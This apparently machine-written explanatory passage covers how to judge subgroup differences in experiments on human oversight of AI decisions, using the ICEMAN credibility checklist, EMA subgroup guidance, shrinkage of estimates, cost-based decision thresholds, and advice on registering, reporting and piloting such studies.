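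The last question applies only to moderators on a continuous scale, such as age. A claim rates "very low" if every answer lowers its credibility. Two "definitely lowers" answers usually limit it to "low", and one limits it to "moderate". A claim with no answers in the first two columns will probably rate "high". The four ratings correspond roughly to probabilities of under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75% that the difference is real. The manual recommends using the overall estimate for every subgroup when that probability is below 50%.

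Past medical trials show why it matters whether researchers predicted the direction of a subgroup effect. An early trial of aspirin found, unexpectedly, that it prevented strokes in men but not in women. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years before later trials failed to find the difference. In another trial, researchers compared patients by star sign to show how little a subgroup pattern can mean. Aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra and clearly helpful to the rest.

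A subgroup claim can also do fairly well on the checklist even if the analysis wasn't fully planned in advance. In a large trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, early treatment prevented deaths, but treatment more than three hours after injury seemed to increase them. The interaction between treatment and delay had a p-value below 0.0001, and the benefit fell steadily as the delay grew. The researchers called the analysis exploratory, but Schandelmaier and colleagues rate its credibility as "moderate".

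Now consider the claim that younger Greek teachers defer more to harsh AI marks. The checklist applies because taking part in an experiment cannot change someone's age. The answers are:

1. The public plan predicted no difference by age, and one of the researchers called the result "counterintuitive". At best, this probably lowers credibility.
2. The article offers no clear earlier evidence of the same difference, which also probably lowers it.
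3. The rough p-value for the interaction is 0.1, which definitely lowers it.
4. The researchers examined nine traits and did not correct for the number, so credibility probably falls again.
5. They split teachers at the median age of 51. They did not pick that age to make the difference look large, but nothing about teaching makes it a natural dividing line, and they had not publicly planned it. This probably lowers credibility too.

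All five answers count against the claim, so it rates "very low". The rough p-value hardly affects this rating. If the test in the article's appendix gave 0.02 instead, the third answer would move only to "probably lowers", and the rating would stay the same. A private plan that predicted the direction could improve the rating. Until the researchers release one, a school should use the overall effect of the AI label for teachers of every age.

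ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary, and the group that designed it disagreed about them. Nobody has shown that highly rated claims replicate more often, partly because so few replications have been attempted. ICEMAN also rates whether a difference between subgroups exists, not whether the trait causes it, so a "high" rating would not show that the Dutch scandal made officials more careful.

A "moderate" credibility rating for a subgroup effect may not be enough to act on. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* (2025) applied several checklists to one drug trial and found that the trial researchers' subgroup claims lacked credibility. It rated another subgroup difference "moderate" but still recommended treating it as a hypothesis for a larger study.

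### When the experiment fails overall

When a trial shows no overall benefit, drug companies are tempted to look for a group of patients who did benefit. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019), if the main test fails, regulators cannot treat any further conclusion from that trial as confirmed, and the company should usually run another one.

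The agency allows rare exceptions, for instance when nobody could feasibly repeat the trial. Even then, the company has to show all of the following:

- The subgroup is a recognised and medically relevant one, usually named when the company planned the trial.
- There is a plausible mechanism for a different effect in that group.
- The effect is larger than in the whole trial, with evidence as strong as regulators would normally demand for everyone.
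- Other relevant trials show the same pattern.
- The benefits outweigh the risks in that group, counting harms seen anywhere in the trial.

The company must also explain why a well-planned trial failed if the drug works, and why it cannot run another trial. Listing a trait for later analysis does not count as planning the comparison.

The experiment with AI-written arguments is close to this situation. The arguments did not improve people's accuracy overall, but they seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong. This effect is plausible because an argument for the other answer gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot. But the researchers had not planned the analysis, nobody has repeated it, and another experiment would be cheap. By the agency's standard, a deployer should pay for that experiment before relying on the arguments as a safeguard.

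A treatment can help a small group even when it does not help people on average. Von Hippel and Schuetze give the example of lithium, which has no benefit for most people but helps many with bipolar disorder. Doctors can identify that group by diagnosis. A deployer would need an equally reliable way to tell which reviewers a safeguard helps.

The guideline gives much more weight to signs that a treatment works worse in some group. It notes that interaction tests often miss important differences, and it recommends a looser threshold than 5% when regulators use these tests to look for problems. Companies may shrink surprisingly good subgroup results towards the average, but they may not use shrinkage to dismiss a surprisingly bad one. Oversight experiments should be treated the same way. A weak sign that newcomers miss dangerous errors deserves a closer look, but veterans should not be exempted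 because of a weak sign that they catch nearly everything.

Clinical guideline writers have proposed a stricter test for including subgroup results. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* (2025) sets three requirements: a meaningful overall benefit, a subgroup defined before randomization, and a meaningful interaction. For the interaction, it treats a p-value below 0.05 as sufficient and one between 0.05 and 0.15 as plausible. A result that fails any requirement should normally stay out of the guidelines. Since a p-value of 0.13 would pass, the test works only as a first filter.

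### How far to shrink an estimate

A rating says how believable a difference is, but a deployer also needs a realistic idea of its size. Suppose an experiment finds that a warning helps experienced reviewers more than newcomers by 0.40 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.20. The difference is just significant. Suppose also that true interactions of this kind are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Write d for the estimate, SE for its standard error and τ for the standard deviation of the true interactions:

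shrunk estimate = d × τ² / (τ² + SE²) = 0.40 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.08

The best guess is therefore one-fifth of the published figure. Its remaining uncertainty is:

√[1 / (1/τ² + 1/SE²)] = √(1/125) ≈ 0.09

There is about an 81% chance that the warning helps experienced reviewers more, which makes the direction of the result moderately believable. The reported size is not believable, because there is only about a 9% chance that the difference exceeds 0.20.

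The answer depends heavily on τ, which someone has to choose:

| Typical size of true interactions (τ) | Shrunk estimate | Chance that the direction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 69% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 92% |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 96% |

The median interaction of 0.05 in psychology suggests a τ below 0.10, so the shrunk estimate of 0.08 may still be too high. A researcher with good reasons to expect a large difference could defend a higher τ, preferably in a plan written before seeing the results. The shrunk estimate depends less on τ when there is more data. With four times as many participants and the same raw estimate, the standard error would be 0.10 and the shrunk estimate would rise to 0.20.

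When researchers have many groups, they can estimate τ from the data. Von Hippel and Schuetze compared 92 teacher-training programmes in Texas by their graduates' effects on pupils' reading scores. Seven programmes differed significantly from the average, though chance alone would produce four or five such differences. Only about a quarter of the variation was real, and τ was about 0.02 standard deviations. One programme had an estimated effect of 0.138 with a standard error of 0.055, and another had 0.060 with a standard error of 0.018. The formula shrinks the first estimate to 0.016 and the second to 0.033, so the second programme is probably better despite its smaller original estimate.

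The same method gives a more realistic estimate for the Greek teachers. The AI label's effect was roughly 0.33 points larger on the marking scale for younger teachers than for older ones. That is about 0.25 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15. With τ at 0.10, the difference shrinks to about 0.10 points. If the label's average effect is 0.30 points, the best guesses are 0.35 for younger teachers and 0.25 for older ones, so a school would have little reason to treat them differently.

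### From an estimate to a decision

Whether to act also depends on what happens if the finding turns out to be wrong. Let p be the probability that two groups differ enough to justify a change, G the gain from making the change if they do, and L the loss if they do not. The change is worthwhile when:

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (G + L)

A hypothetical lender suspects that newcomers miss more AI errors than experienced staff. It could add a second check to newcomers' files or drop the existing second check on experienced staff's files. Either check costs €2,000 a month.

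| Per month | Add a check for newcomers | Exempt experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| If the groups really differ | Prevents €5,000 of errors | Lets through €500 of errors |
| If they do not | Prevents €1,000 of errors | Lets through €20,000 of errors |
| Gain if right (G) | €3,000 | €1,500 |
| Loss if wrong (L) | €1,000 | €18,000 |
| Probability needed | 25% | 92% |

A claim rated "low" on ICEMAN could justify the extra check, while even a 75% probability would not justify the exemption. The manual advises ignoring subgroup differences that are less than 50% likely to be real, but that threshold is right only when G and L are equal. When one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, the threshold should be above or below 50%.

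The lender should base G on the shrunk estimate. If it assumes that the number of extra errors the check prevents is proportional to the difference, and uses 0.40 when the true difference is 0.08, it will overestimate that number fivefold.

L depends on how quickly the lender can reverse a mistake. The lender can drop an unnecessary check once it notices that the check finds nothing. A mistaken exemption is harder to notice because nobody is looking at the exempted files. Suppose the lender keeps checking a small random sample of them and can discover a mistake within a month. It then risks a single loss of €18,000 for a gain of €36,000 over two years if the exemption is right. Ignoring the cost of the sample, the probability of being right needed to justify the exemption falls from 92% to 33%.

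That calculation works when a lender risks its own money, but not when the state wrongly accuses a family of fraud, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, because repaying the money later does not undo the harm. A public agency should treat such losses as irreversible and set the threshold close to the top of the scale. It would also have to check that an exemption is compatible with its oversight duties under the EU's AI Act.

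Whether to act before the next study depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose a better experiment would take six months. If the lender thinks there is a 40% chance that newcomers really miss more, adding the check now is worth an average of €600 a month, or €3,600 by the time the results arrive, so it should start the check and run the study alongside it. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that experienced staff are safe to exempt, exempting them now would lose an average of €3,375 a month, or about €20,000 over the six months, so it should wait for the results.

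A deployer can often avoid choosing between groups by basing the rule on cases, for example by requiring a second check on low marks. An employer also then does not have to justify treating staff differently by age.

### What to register, report and replicate

Institutions can get ideas for safeguards from published experiments, but they cannot learn from them how their own reviewers will use their own systems. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how an experiment's design could change people's readiness to follow an algorithm. People might follow it more when they see its advice on most cases, and less when it raises too many alarms or makes visible mistakes. If so, an experiment that provides advice on half the cases may not predict how people will respond when every case comes with advice.

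A pilot should therefore use the real system at its normal error rate, with some known errors hidden among ordinary cases. Suppose 40 reviewers each handle 200 files, and 5% of the recommendations are wrong. That gives 400 chances to catch an error. If reviewers catch 60% on average and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the pilot can estimate the overall rate to within about 7 points. It could reliably detect a difference between two groups of 20 reviewers only if the gap were about 19 points or more. The pilot can test whether oversight works at the institution and reveal a group that is failing badly, but it is too small to rank groups with similar catch rates.

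The staggered design by Wang and Baiocchi would suit a pilot in which habits may change over time. They also show how to divide a fixed number of reviewers among the design's groups to keep the estimates as precise as possible in the worst case.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a draft, proposed making randomized trials of human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. It added that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if human oversight cannot prevent its biases. Compulsory trials would be expensive for small providers, and a trial by the provider would still leave open how each customer's staff behave. But the following steps are within reach of most researchers and large deployers:

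- Register the one to three comparisons that could change a deployment rule, including the expected direction and the smallest difference that would matter.
- Report the interaction with its interval, the size of each group and every trait examined. Put the same cautions in the abstract and the press release as in the results.
- Report how many errors each group catches and how many correct outputs it overrides, as well as how much the safeguard changes these numbers.
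- Publish a shrunk estimate beside the original, and show how it changes with different values of τ.
- Replicate the comparison with new people, in a sample large enough to detect a difference half the size of the first estimate.
- Pilot the safeguard at the institution that will use it, and keep checking a random sample of every group's decisions after launch.
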